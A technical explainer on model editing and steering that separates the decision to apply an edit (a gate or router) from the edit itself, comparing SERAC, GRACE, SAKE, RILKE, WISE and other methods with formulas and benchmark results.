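# Separating the decision to intervene from the intervention in model editing and steering

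## What does it mean to separate the decision to edit from the edit?

A language model's knowledge and habits stay roughly fixed after training, and training it again is expensive. Model editing changes how the model responds to some inputs without retraining it. The aim is usually to correct a fact that was wrong or has gone out of date (knowledge editing), though developers also edit models to change an opinion, a tone or a habit such as flattering the user. Every method must determine which inputs should get a different response and what that response should be. Some methods do both with a single change to the model. Others use a *gate*, which determines whether to act on a given input, and a separate *edit*, the change that the gate switches on. The *base model* is the model with no edit applied. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) made the division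 explicit with SERAC, an editor that uses one small network to determine *when* predictions should change and another to determine *how*.

### Weights, activations and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called hidden activations. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each prompt.

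Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The most common tool is the steering vector. To compute one, a researcher runs the model on prompts that show some behaviour and on prompts that do not, then subtracts the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. Adding this vector to the residual stream, at a chosen layer and scale, pushes the output towards the behaviour, and subtracting it does the opposite.

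A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) is a small trainable attachment to a weight matrix. Replacing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W would take about 16.8 million new numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, B and A, which together hold only 65,536 numbers at rank 8 but whose product BA is the same size as W. The layer then computes Wx + BAx. Engineers can merge BA into W permanently, or keep it separate so they can load, unload or swap it. A gate can switch a separate adapter on or off.

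### The scope of an edit

Andy Burnham became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, according to the government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). The transcript *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026) bears the same date. A model whose training data ends earlier that year will still answer "Keir Starmer". To correct it, someone writes an edit that pairs the prompt "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer "Andy Burnham".

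That edit should work on more than one exact string of words. Mitchell and colleagues define the edit scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Their example used the same office, with Boris Johnson as the new answer. Five questions show which inputs are in scope.

| Question | Relation to the edit | Base model's answer | Right result after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Edited prompt | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
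| Who is the UK PM? | Rewording, in scope | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK PM. | Entailed question, in scope | True | False |
| Who is the UK's deputy prime minister? | Near negative, out of scope | David Lammy | David Lammy |
| Why is the sky blue? | Unrelated, out of scope | Rayleigh scattering | Rayleigh scattering |

A *near negative* is an out-of-scope input that closely resembles an in-scope one. The deputy prime minister question shares a country and most of its words with the edited prompt, and Mitchell and colleagues list it among the hard cases in the slides presenting their work. If the gate applies the edit to that question and the model answers "Andy Burnham", that is a *misfire*. If the gate doesn't apply the edit to "Who is the UK PM?" and the model gives the old answer, that is a *miss*. *Selectivity* means avoiding both errors, which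 here requires changing the first three rows of the table and leaving the last two as they were.

The field has three standard measures for this. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, write each of them as an average of yes-or-no scores:

- *Reliability* is the share of edited prompts on which the edited model's most probable answer is the new one.
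- *Generality* (their word is generalization) is the same share, counted over rewordings.
- *Locality* is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited model's output equals the base model's.

Locality compares the edited model's answers with the base model's, even when the base model is wrong. David Lammy lost his post as deputy prime minister on the day Burnham arrived (Morning Star, *Burnham takes over, tackling homelessness and firing rightwingers*, 2026). The answer "David Lammy" is therefore out of date, but it still counts as a success for locality because the edit concerned only who is prime minister. Correcting the deputy requires a second edit. Mitchell and colleagues accordingly train their editor to preserve the base model's predictions on out-of-scope inputs, mostly without using correct answers for them.

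The entailed question fits none of the three measures. It is in scope, but it is not a rewording, and its correct answer ("False") appears nowhere in the edit. Ren and colleagues score such cases under a fourth heading, portability, and note that many studies omit it. Answering some entailed questions also requires knowledge that the edit does not supply. To say which constituency the prime minister represents, a model has to know that Burnham sits for Makerfield, a seat he won only in June 2026. A gate could correctly fire on that question and the model could still answer it wrong.

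The boundary is not always clear, either. Andy Burnham became leader of the Labour Party four days before he became prime minister. Does the edit "Andy Burnham is prime minister" also cover the question "Who leads the Labour Party?" The edit does not strictly entail an answer, though most British readers would infer one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so they specify it by example, with sampled inputs that should change and sampled inputs that should not.

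### A common form for gated edits

Most of the methods that separate the two components fit one formula:

h′ = h + g(x) · e(x, h)

Here x is the input and h is the hidden activation where the method intervenes. The gate g(x) is a number, usually between 0 and 1. The edit e(x, h) is the vector to add, and h′ is the activation that the later layers receive. A hard gate is always 0 or 1, whereas a soft gate can take values in between and so apply an edit at partial strength. For a steering vector, e is a fixed vector v times a fixed scale. For an adapter, e is BAh, which varies with the activation. An editor that overrides the model's answer also fits this form if h is the base model's output scores and e is the desired scores minus h.

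*Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026), a method for installing many facts at once, uses almost exactly this form. A small network reads the hidden activation and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, g is 1 and the method adds its edit vector; otherwise g is 0 and the activation passes through unchanged. The threshold function is flat on either side of its jump, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to train the network. The method therefore applies the threshold in the forward pass but computes gradients in the backward pass as though it were not there, a technique called the "straight-through estimator".

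When the system holds several edits, something must also choose among them, and a gate that does so is a *router*. The formula then becomes

h′ = h + g(x) · Σₖ wₖ(x) eₖ(x, h)

where each eₖ is one stored edit, adapter or expert (a small specialised sub-network) and the weights wₖ determine how much of each to apply. A router that picks a single winner sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. This adds a way to fail. Suppose the system also stores an edit about the new chancellor of the exchequer. A router that meets "Who is the UK PM?" and selects the chancellor's edit was right to act and wrong in what it applied. Choosing well is also no substitute for the gate. However large the collection, some stored edit will always be the closest match to a question about the colour of the sky, and if the weights must add up to 1, the system will apply it unless g can shut it off.

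The separation comes from how people build the system. The gate g has its own parameters or its own rule, and an experimenter can retrain or replace it while the edit e stays fixed. The formula alone does not establish this separation, because one can always multiply g into e, call the product "the edit", and define the gate as 1 everywhere.

### Methods with no explicit gate

ROME, a well-known knowledge editor from 2022, changes the weights directly. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes it as treating one block in the middle of the network as a linear associative memory (in effect a lookup table from input vectors to output vectors) and solving for a rank-one update that writes in the new fact. A rank-one update is the product of two vectors, u and v, so for any vector k that enters the altered matrix, the output shifts by

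(v · k) u

This resembles the gated form, with the overlap v · k in place of g. But the overlap can take any size and either sign, whereas g is a yes-or-no decision, and the overlap is exactly zero only when k is perpendicular to v. ROME also does not fit it to labelled examples of questions that the edit should leave unchanged. The new weights alone determine which questions the edit affects. Two questions about the same country are likely to produce similar vectors, and if they do, a question about the deputy prime minister gets much of the change meant for questions about the prime minister.

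Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why such effects can spread well beyond the neighbours of the edited fact. The activations in a trained model vary much more along some directions than others. In the fifteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measured strength of the strongest direction is more than four million times that of the weakest. The theory divides the shift that an edit causes along each direction by the typical size of the activations there. A shift that would be negligible along a strong direction can far exceed the typical activation along a weak one, and in their measurements a single edit often exceeded the typical size along many directions. They concede that a direction that is easily disrupted may not be important, so the theory explains how damage could spread but not how much there will be. In their experiments, though, weight-editing methods consistently harmed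 the model's general abilities. When Singh applied ROME's edits one after another to GPT-2-XL, both locality and the retention of earlier edits had fallen to zero by the twenty-fifth edit. Not all weight-editing methods fail this way, since MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, held up in a similar test on the larger GPT-J-6B.

The simplest ungated intervention is a steering vector that a developer adds to every input, with g fixed at 1. It is applied as strongly to a request for a recipe as to the conversations it was meant for. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with what the user seems to believe), compares three interventions with different degrees of restraint. The first subtracts a direction unconditionally; the second subtracts an amount that depends on how much of the user's belief the activation carries; the third uses a learned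 gate. Even the unconditional version acts only at the token where the model picks its answer to a multiple-choice question, so it has no effect on plain text, which has no such token. Restricting an intervention to certain positions can therefore prevent some unwanted changes, as a gate would, although the restriction doesn't depend on what the input is about.

### Reasons to separate them, and the cost

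The most concrete advantage is that the base model's behavior stays the same when no edit applies. With a hard gate at 0, the formula reduces to h′ = h, and the model computes what it would have computed without the editor. Singh built an editor called INLAY on this principle and reports that the output is bit-for-bit identical when no edit fires. Soft gates generally lose that guarantee because a smooth score rarely reaches exactly zero. The guarantee also holds only when the gate stays shut, and the gate may open or stay shut on the wrong inputs.

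Edits stored outside the weights are also easy to remove. In INLAY, each edit is a row in a table. Writing a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting it removes the edit, which Singh notes can matter where the law requires removal. To undo a weight edit, an engineer must restore a saved copy of the weights or subtract the stored change, and any later edits computed on top of it may no longer work. Because Mitchell and colleagues keep the editor separate from the model, they can also attach one trained editor to several base models without changing the editor.

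Separating the decision from the edit also makes errors easier to diagnose. If an edited model still answers "Keir Starmer" to a reworded question, the gate may have failed to fire, or it may have fired and the edit was too weak to change the answer. The two cases can't be told apart from the output alone. If the components are separate, an experimenter can substitute an *oracle gate*, which receives the true in-scope or out-of-scope label, and see which errors remain. Hinkley and Najafirad (2026), in *Residual Paving*, do this with a controller that multiplies one gate by a weighted mixture of edits, replacing only the gate.

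However, a separate gate is a second component that can fail. The model answers an in-scope question correctly only if the gate fires and the edit then works. If each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the other, both succeed about 90% of the time. The gate also has to run on every input, including the great majority that no edit concerns, while a weight edit adds no computation when the model runs.

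Singh's comparison on GPT-J-6B suggests how large the loss can be. WISE, an editor that stores new facts in a side memory and routes to it as the model generates text, gave the right answer on 66.67% of 147 edits, while ROME, which has no gate, did so on 83.67%. Yet the software's own check had reported that WISE's edit took hold in 141 of the 147 cases. Singh attributes the gap to the routing step. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from scoring, since the software's check and Singh's test count success differently. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, WISE scored higher than both ROME and INLAY. GRACE, another editor with a gate, scored zero on GPT-J-6B, where its gate rarely fired on rewordings.

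## How do editors with an external memory decide that a stored edit applies?

An editor with an external memory leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores its edits separately. For each new query, it must decide whether any stored edit applies. The two basic approaches come from SERAC and GRACE, both from 2022. SERAC learns from labelled examples which queries an edit covers, while GRACE applies an edit when the query's activation falls within a certain distance of a stored one. SAKE, RILKE and selective contextual reasoning, all from 2025, each modify one of these approaches.

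### A trained classifier over stored text

SERAC stores each edit as about 3 kilobytes of plain text. The text is usually the edited question with its new answer, but it can also describe a behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues changed a chatbot's opinion of vaccines with an edit that contained only the topic and the word "positive".

When a query x arrives, a *scope classifier* g reads it alongside each stored edit z and outputs the probability that x is in that edit's scope. SERAC keeps only the highest-scoring edit, z\*, and compares its score with 0.5:

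output = c(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the base model and c is the *counterfactual model*, a second language model that takes the edit and the query together as input and answers as though the edit were true. The base model does not contribute to an edited answer. In the question-answering experiments, the counterfactual model was much smaller than the base model, so a query in scope took 31 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the base model alone and 92 for a query that the classifier checked and sent to the base model.

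Mitchell and colleagues built the classifier in two ways. The version that needs less computation turns the query and the edit into separate vectors and treats the negative squared distance between them as a log-probability, so the score is g = exp(−d²). A score of 0.5 corresponds to d² = ln 2, or a distance of about 0.83, which is in effect a radius around each edit in a space shaped by training. The other version, cross-attention, needs more computation because it feeds both texts through one network, which can compare them word by word.

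For training, each edit comes with an example in scope and an example out of scope, and the classifier minimises

−[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

on average. The harder datasets include near negatives, which the researchers found by searching for questions with high semantic similarity to the edited one. They trained the counterfactual model separately and only on examples in scope, so it has never met an edit that doesn't apply to the question beside it.

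With ten edits in memory, SERAC answered 98.6% of in-scope questions correctly on a standard question-answering test and changed 0.9% of out-of-scope answers. On a harder version that added entailed questions and near negatives, the figures were 91.3% and 2.8%. SERAC's classifier and counterfactual model are separate networks, so the researchers could score each one alone. On the hard in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%, so most of the errors there came from the classifier failing to recognize that an edit applied. On near negatives, the classifier was right 96.7% of the time.

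The classifier did much worse on fact-checking, where it recognised only 70.6% of the near negatives. Many claims in that dataset depend on quantities. The vectors that summarise "105,000 coronavirus deaths" and "111,000 coronavirus deaths" may be almost the same, although the second claim can be false when evidence supports the first. Cross-attention cut the share of changed out-of-scope answers from 24.7% to 7.4% with the same underlying network, while a larger network helped little.

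A trained classifier needs a dataset of edits with labelled examples before the first real edit arrives. Mitchell and colleagues also tested a baseline without one. It stored the base model's average activation for each edited question and returned the stored answer to any query whose activation fell within a fixed distance. On the standard test, its 94.4% success rate was close to SERAC's. On the harder test, its success rate fell to 51.5% and it changed 13.2% of out-of-scope answers. Some of these failures come from the lookup table rather than the gate, because a table that stores "Andy Burnham" can't return "False" for a true-or-false question, even when the gate correctly matches the question to the edit.

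### Radii around stored activations

GRACE is similar to that lookup table but more elaborate. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) wanted to repair a deployed model one error at a time, using only the failed prompt and the right answer, without rewordings, near negatives or access to the model's training data.

GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. An entry in the codebook has three parts:

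- a key k, the activation that entered the layer when the model read the failed prompt;
- a value v, a vector that takes the place of the layer's output and that 100 steps of gradient descent have tuned until the model gives the new answer;
- a radius ε, which sets how close a later activation must come to the key.

For a new query, GRACE takes the activation a that enters the layer and finds the nearest key, k\*. If h is the layer's ordinary output, the rule is

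h′ = v\* if ‖a − k\*‖ < ε\*, and h otherwise

This fits the common form for gated edits, with a hard gate and e = v\* − h. In a text generator, the value v\* replaces only the activation of the prompt's last token. In a classifier such as BERT, it replaces the activation of every token.

GRACE changes the radii as edits arrive. Every new key starts with the same radius, which the user sets. Suppose it is 3, and a new edit is at distance d from the nearest existing key, whose radius is ε. If d is greater than ε + 3, the two balls cannot overlap and GRACE adds a new entry. If the edit is closer than that and has the same answer as the existing key, GRACE adds no entry and enlarges the existing radius to ε + 3. If it is closer but has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the balls only touch.

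Merging can keep the codebook small. After 1,000 edits to a small T5 model on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GRACE held only 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. When the answers were whole sentences from Wikipedia, edits rarely shared an answer, so 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys.

A weakness of these rules is that enlarging a radius to cover one new prompt expands the ball in every direction, including directions where no one has seen a related question. Only another edit with a different answer can shrink it. GRACE's codebook doesn't record questions that the model already answers correctly, so it contains no information about where an edit should not apply until GRACE has applied the edit there and someone has noticed the mistake.

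The starting radius therefore matters a good deal. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5 with starting radii including 0.1 and 3.0, and tested the model on held-out rewordings. Compared with a larger radius, a small one better preserved performance on the original test questions, but it required many more keys and covered fewer rewordings. The choice of layer also mattered. Edits in the middle of the network generalised, while edits in the last block they tried did not generalise at all at small radii.

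On larger models, GRACE's gate has hardly generalised. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) used GRACE to make 839 edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. The edited model gave the new answer to 91.90% of the edited prompts but to only 0.36% of their rewordings, the same as before editing. The rewordings lay too far from the keys for the default radius, and widening it to 15 barely helped. He and colleagues suggest that a single token's activation carries too little information to group questions by meaning. Singh's zero for GRACE on GPT-J-6B is also consistent with poor generalisation on larger models. GRACE may have succeeded on T5 partly because that model had already been trained to answer questions.

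### Two questions followed through both editors

Suppose SERAC and GRACE each store one edit, which makes Andy Burnham the UK prime minister, and GRACE's key has radius 3. The query is "Who is the UK PM?" and the near negative is "Who is the UK's deputy prime minister?" The scores and distances below are invented to show each way the gate can act.

| Question | SERAC's score | GRACE's distance | Gate | Likely answer |
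|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK PM? | 0.9 | 2 | Fires correctly | Andy Burnham |
| Who is the UK PM? | 0.4 | 4 | Misses | Keir Starmer |
| Who is the UK's deputy prime minister? | 0.2 | 5 | Stays shut correctly | David Lammy |
| Who is the UK's deputy prime minister? | 0.6 | 2.5 | Misfires | Andy Burnham |

The two editors fail on the same questions but for different reasons. SERAC fails to apply a relevant edit if it didn't learn from its training examples that "PM" and "prime minister" are the same office. When it wrongly applies the edit to the deputy question, it sends the question to a counterfactual model trained only on relevant edits. That model was right on 4.2% of near negatives in the error analysis by Mitchell and colleagues. SERAC can't draw on the base model's knowledge of David Lammy, because it doesn't use the base model once the gate has fired.

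GRACE does not apply the edit if the abbreviation moves the last token's activation more than 3 units from the key. When it applies the edit to a prompt it shouldn't, the base model's later layers still run, but they start from a vector that gradient descent tuned to produce "Andy Burnham".

Repairing the misfire also has different effects in SERAC and GRACE. Suppose that someone notices the wrong answer about the deputy and stores "David Lammy" as a second edit. SERAC's classifier scores each stored edit separately, so the new entry doesn't change the prime minister edit's score for "Who is the UK PM?". In GRACE, the new key lies 2.5 units from the old one and has a different answer, so both radii become 1.25. The deputy question now gets the right answer, but the prime minister edit misses "Who is the UK PM?", which is 2 units from its key. The model goes back to "Keir Starmer" or, worse,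 answers "David Lammy" if the question falls inside the deputy's ball.

SERAC and GRACE also differ on questions whose answers follow from an edit. Given "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK PM", SERAC's counterfactual model can use the edit to infer the answer "False", while GRACE can only supply its stored vector for "Andy Burnham". Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that changing the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't update the model's answer about the second-to-last one.

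### What a distance threshold trades away

GRACE's key comes from one wording of one question. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) instead represent each edit with many wordings. They have a language model write about 100 paraphrases for each edit and, for some tests, questions whose answers follow from the new fact. They run these prompts through the model to be edited and collect the last token's activations in the last layer, which form the *source* cloud. They then run the same prompts with an instruction in front that makes the model give the new answer, and these activations form the *target* cloud.

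The gate compares a new query's representation r with the centre r̄ of the stored prompts, and fires if

‖r − r̄‖ < ε

In the main experiments r is an embedding of the prompt, and ε is a fixed number that the user chooses. If the gate fires, SAKE replaces the last activation h with

m(h) = Ah + b

where

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2) and b = μₜ − Aμₛ

The μ's and Σ's are the means and covariance matrices of the source and target clouds. This is the optimal transport map between two normal distributions, which moves the first onto the second with the least total movement. In one dimension, it reduces to m(h) = μₜ + (σₜ/σₛ)(h − μₛ), which takes the activation's offset from the old mean, rescales it to the new spread, and adds it to the new mean. GRACE gives every query that matches a key the same vector, whereas SAKE keeps some of the differences between queries, so it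 may answer an entailed question differently from the edited one.

The miss rate is the share of rewordings that lie farther than the threshold ε from the centre, and the misfire rate is the share of out-of-scope questions that lie within ε. Raising ε never increases the miss rate and never lowers the misfire rate. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every rewording lies closer to the centre than every out-of-scope question. If the two groups overlap, changing ε can only trade one error for the other, and reducing both requires a representation that separates the groups better.

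Scialanga and colleagues varied the threshold ε on the first 150 edits of CounterFact, a benchmark of invented facts, and measured accuracy on the edited prompt, generality, and specificity (their word for locality). As ε rose, generality increased and specificity decreased. Accuracy should depend less on ε, since the edited prompt probably lies near the centre of its paraphrases and so needs only a small threshold.

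They settled on a threshold of 6.75 for this benchmark. Over 2,000 edits it gave these results, with ROME for comparison:

| Model | Editor | Accuracy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | SAKE | 97.00 | 84.85 | 84.52 |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 99.55 | 73.70 | 82.67 |
| Llama 2-7B | SAKE | 97.70 | 82.03 | 85.59 |
| Llama 2-7B | ROME | 99.95 | 68.20 | 93.48 |

On Llama 2-7B, SAKE scored about 14 points higher than ROME on generality and about 8 points lower on specificity. The gain in generality depends on the map as well as the gate. When Scialanga and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the map with a plain steering vector, μₜ − μₛ, generality on GPT2-XL fell from 84.85 to 35.45.

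The specificity figures also somewhat overstate how well the gate works. CounterFact's out-of-scope prompts ask for the same relation about a different subject. On a second benchmark, whose out-of-scope prompts keep the subject and change the relation, SAKE left the answer unchanged only 58.39% of the time on GPT2-XL and 56.93% on Llama 2-7B, even though the thresholds were tighter, at 5.5 and 5.3, which should have reduced misfires. The stored prompts for the second benchmark included entailed questions, which may have shifted the centre towards other facts about the same subject, so the comparison is not clean. Still, a gate that measures closeness to a topic is likely to have trouble with questions that keep the subject and change the relation.

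### Choosing the nearest of many edits

As the number of edits grows, a query may lie near several of them, and the gate has to become a router. RILKE, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, trains a small module for each fact and files it under a key. The key is the activation of the edited question's last token at a middle layer, the fifteenth of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the version that Liu and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, the router picks the stored key kⱼ with the highest cosine similarity to the query's activation a:

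j\* = argmaxⱼ (a · kⱼ) / (‖a‖ ‖kⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the winning similarity is above 0.9, RILKE applies the matching module, and otherwise it does nothing. The module computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The four rows of R are mutually perpendicular directions in activation space. Rh gives the activation's position along these directions, Ah + b gives the position that replaces it, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

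A reworded question usually produces an activation close to the stored key but rarely identical to it. Liu and colleagues therefore add random noise to the activation during training and penalise the module if the model's output changes. After 1,000 edits, the average cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the model's answers to reworded questions and those of the target answers was 0.963 with this training and 0.909 without it. This score doesn't measure the share of correct answers. The improvement came without any change to the router.

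After those 1,000 edits, which had long, free-form answers, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 0.633 to 0.622. The largest test of the whole system used 3,000 zsRE edits. Reliability was 0.99, generality 0.71 and locality 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.98, 0.70 and 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the same test, GRACE had perfect locality on both models, but its generality was 0.01 on Llama and zero on Qwen, so its gate must have stayed shut for almost everything except the edited prompts.

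Liu and colleagues also tested the router alone, with 15,000 zsRE edits in the store. Its first choice was the right module only 51% of the time. A retrieval system with an extra re-ranking step reached 48%, so the difficulty is not unique to this router. On a different collection of more than 1,500 facts, a variant of RILKE that shares modules among similar edits had routed over 95% of rewordings correctly. The drop can't be attributed to the number of edits alone, because the two datasets also differ in content and the shared modules make the choice easier.

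One routing error shows that the activations can respond more to the word "evidence" than to the person named or the thing asked. The store held a question about Žarko Petan's occupation that included the phrase "based on the evidence provided". The rewording "What does the evidence suggest about Žarko Petan's profession?" went instead to a module for questions such as where Vera Dua was born "and how is it supported by evidence".

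RILKE's similarity cut-off of 0.9 can also let through an edit about the wrong person. To show that activations track meaning, Liu and colleagues compare a stored question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion with a rewording, which had a similarity of 0.98, and with a question of nearly the same form about William Watson's achievements in medicine, which had a similarity of 0.93. They conclude that the router filters out such lookalikes. The rewording does score higher, but the question about Watson is still above the cut-off. If the store holds an edit about Watson, RILKE will apply that one and no harm is done. If it doesn't, and nothing else is closer, RILKE will apply the edit about Bae to the question about Watson.

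The router's test on unrelated questions would not reveal this. It rejected more than 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions, but exam questions seldom resemble a request for someone's career achievements. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would exclude Watson and keep this rewording, but would miss any rewording that scores below 0.95.

### Asking the language model itself

He et al. plotted how closely four types of prompt matched the stored facts. Questions about the same subject but a different relation were highly similar to those facts, so they concluded that similarity can't determine whether an edit applies. Their alternative, *selective contextual reasoning*, stores each edit as a sentence and has the language model make that decision.

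It works in two stages. A retriever, which is a small network trained for search, picks the k stored sentences most similar to the query. The language model then receives these sentences and the query, with an instruction to return the fact that best matches what the question asks, or "no relevant fact" if none can answer it. If it returns a fact z, the system puts z into the prompt and has the model answer on that basis. Otherwise the model sees only the original query. With J for the judgement and Rₖ(x) for the retrieved sentences, the rule is

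output = f(z, x) if J(x, Rₖ(x)) = z, and f(x) if J finds no relevant fact

There is no threshold, and neither the gate nor the edit needs training. The retriever can return loosely related facts, such as one about the prime minister for a question about the deputy, because the model then checks whether they apply. The drawback is an extra run of the full model on every query.

He and colleagues compared this method with ten editors on three models and two datasets, making all the edits one after another before testing. The out-of-scope questions were near negatives. For example, after an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, one question was about his mother's name. Portability covered questions whose answers follow from the edit, such as the currency of his country. An answer counted as correct if the target appeared in the first 30 tokens. The results below, in per cent,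 are for 839 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.37 | 83.55 | 97.96 | 35.29 |
| GRACE | 95.35 | 0.12 | 98.44 | 8.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.52 | 42.43 | 16.88 | 13.84 |
| WISE | 1.91 | 2.38 | 88.72 | 6.42 |
| ROME | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.54 | 0.60 |

AlphaEdit is a weight editor designed to confine its changes to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. The other four editors that ran on this model scored below 11% on every measure, and two of the ten ran out of memory. Selective contextual reasoning had the highest average in all six combinations of model and dataset. GRACE had the highest reliability in all six but nearly always failed on rewordings.

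The new method's margin over the weight editors would be smaller in a less demanding test. ROME and several others were not built for hundreds of successive edits, and AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama-2, where He and colleagues used settings that its developers had tuned for Llama-3. SERAC, the method most similar to the new one, was not among the ten. The comparison with GRACE is fairer because GRACE was designed for long sequences of edits, and it shows that an editor can achieve high locality without losing nearly all generality.

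The experiment doesn't report how often the model judged relevance correctly, so it is harder to say how much the gate contributed to the result. A wrong judgement may also do less damage here than in GRACE. A model can still name DiCaprio's mother after reading in its prompt that he is Syrian, but it probably can't after GRACE has overwritten its activation.

The method also depends on the model's skill. Mitchell and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2022. SERAC's classifier decided whether an edit applied, and the base model answered with the retrieved edit in its prompt. Their T5 model answered only 48.7% of in-scope questions correctly, compared with 98.6% for SERAC with its counterfactual model. In the 2025 experiments, reliability on the DiCaprio dataset was 52.32% with Llama-2 and 92.37% with Llama-3.1. The same model judges relevance and writes the answer, so an improvement in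 either skill could explain the higher score. The retriever mattered less. On zsRE, replacing it with either of two others lowered the average score by less than three points on every model.

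## How do editors route inputs among adapters and experts?

Selective contextual reasoning leaves the model unchanged and puts the edit in the prompt. Other editors train new facts into extra weights and send only some inputs through them. Extra weights can generalise better than a stored vector, because training can make them respond to many wordings of a question. But when several edits share the same weights, writing one can damage another. The editors below each divide their extra weights differently, and the division determines what the router chooses between.

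### A side memory whose edit is also its gate

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network. Its first stage turns a token's hidden activation into a longer list of numbers, *a*, and a final matrix *W* turns *a* into the vector that the network adds to the residual stream. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies *W* at one fairly late layer (such as layer 27 of 32), trains the edits into the copy *W′*, called a side memory, and keeps the original.

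To choose between the two matrices, WISE measures how much difference the copy would make:

Δ(x) = ‖(W′ − W) a(x)‖

The layer uses W′ if Δ(x) exceeds a threshold ε, and W otherwise. In the common form for gated edits, e is (W′ − W)a, and g is 1 whenever the length of e exceeds ε. WISE therefore computes its gate from the size of the edit, without a separate gating network.

This works only if the edit is large for the right inputs, so WISE trains for that too. To the ordinary loss for producing the new answer, it adds

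max(0, Δ(x_irr) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(x_edit)) + max(0, γ − [Δ(x_edit) − Δ(x_irr)])

where x_edit is an edited prompt and x_irr an unrelated one. With the usual settings of α = 5, β = 20 and γ = 10, the loss pushes Δ below 5 for unrelated prompts and above 20 for edited ones, with a gap of at least 10 between them. The threshold ε is the smallest Δ that WISE has recorded for any edited prompt, so one weakly stored edit lowers the threshold for every later query.

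Wang and colleagues tested this extra loss by leaving it out. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, locality fell from 1.00 to 0.72, but reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generality from 0.72 to 0.79. The gate may have opened more often and missed fewer edits, or W′ may have fitted the new answers better once it no longer had to keep Δ small elsewhere. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same matrix is both gate and edit. Singh attributes WISE's lost edits on GPT-J-6B to routing that fails while the model generates text, and WISE routes inputs by this same comparison of Δ with ε.

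WISE also tries to stop edits from overwriting each other. It divides them into groups and gives each group its own copy of W, in which a random mask lets only a fraction ρ of the entries change. To merge the copies, it drops small changes, finds the dominant sign among the remaining changes to each entry, and averages the changes that have that sign. With two copies and ρ = 0.2, about 4% of entries change in both. The best settings had an overlap near 3%, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a compromise, because some shared entries help the copies merge but too many create conflicts.

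In another version, WISE keeps several side memories and uses the one with the largest Δ. After 3,000 edits, the average of reliability, generality and locality was 0.73. An oracle that always chose the right memory raised the average to 0.82, so wrong choices had lowered it by 0.09. Even with the oracle, reliability was only 0.75, and better routing could not have raised it further.

### Sparse writing and matched reading

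MEMOIR separates the gate from the edit more cleanly. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, add a memory matrix Wₘ that has the same shape as W and starts at zero. Each edit can change only some of its columns. A mask m, which is a list of ones and zeros, selects them:

output = Wa + Wₘ(m ⊙ a)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. If a column's mask entry is zero, the column adds nothing to the output, and training on that edit doesn't change the column.

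MEMOIR computes the mask from the prompt in three steps:

- It averages a over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, so that features that are large for every prompt don't dominate.
- It marks the largest entries of the result, 4,096 out of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B.
- It shuffles the marks with a random permutation that it chose once and never changes.

Without the permutation, every edit would write to the columns that matter most for its prompt, where changes are most likely to disturb other knowledge. Similar prompts still get similar masks because the permutation is fixed.

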